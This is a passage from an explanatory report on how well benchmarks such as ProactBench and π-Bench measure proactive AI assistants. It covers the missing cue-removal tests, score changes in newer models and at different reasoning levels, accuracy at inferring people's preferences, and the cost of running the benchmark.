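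Only 15 of the 42 participants had real-life records suitable for the questions about help. Zhang and colleagues filled gaps in the logs with synthetic events, which make up about half of the total.

### The missing test of the cues

Neither ProactBench nor *π-Bench* reports removing its cues within a conversation. *π-Bench* removed earlier sessions. Harfi and colleagues' closest analysis concerns how long ago a detail came up, and it leaves every cue in place. It is therefore unknown how many of GPT-5.5's passes on critical turns came from combining cues and how many came from advice that would have been useful anyway.

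Zhang and colleagues did run such a test by removing the clues to people's preferences that they had planted in the synthetic events, which lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points. The models also had a deliberately vague summary of each person's survey answers, which may have made up for some of the missing clues. An assistant in ProactBench has no such summary, so if removing the cues there lowered the pass rate by only a few points, most of the score would reflect good general advice.

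### Newer models

In May 2026, the *π-Bench* results page listed the same nine models as the paper, and neither benchmark appears to have published scores for later models. Related tests suggest that the spring results are out of date. In *HALO*, the acceptance rate for the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash was 17 points higher than for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which appears in both main benchmarks. The newer model also used about four times as much reasoning and more than twice as many rounds of searching.

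Reasoning effort can also change a single model's score. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol at several levels of reasoning. Its score for task capability rose from 50.0 out of 100 with no reasoning to 58.9 at the highest level, while its scores for user trust barely changed. The test has only ten scenarios and three simulated users, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The result still suggests that a ProactBench score may depend on a model's settings as well as on the model.

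Understanding people from indirect evidence remains difficult for newer models too. Zhang and colleagues tested 54 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on multiple-choice questions about the participants' preferences. The highest accuracy was 55.0% with a participant's full log, and 73.2% with the log, a profile of the person and the survey summary. Guessing among the four options would give about 25%. They reported results for only ten models, none among the newest, on the separate task of predicting when people wanted help.

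These tests are too different from ProactBench to predict how a current model would score on it. Running the benchmark would show the score directly and cheaply. Harfi and colleagues put the cost for all 16 models at $300 to $500 in fees plus some computing time, and testing a commercial model takes 15 to 30 minutes. A high score would still need checking against private scenarios.
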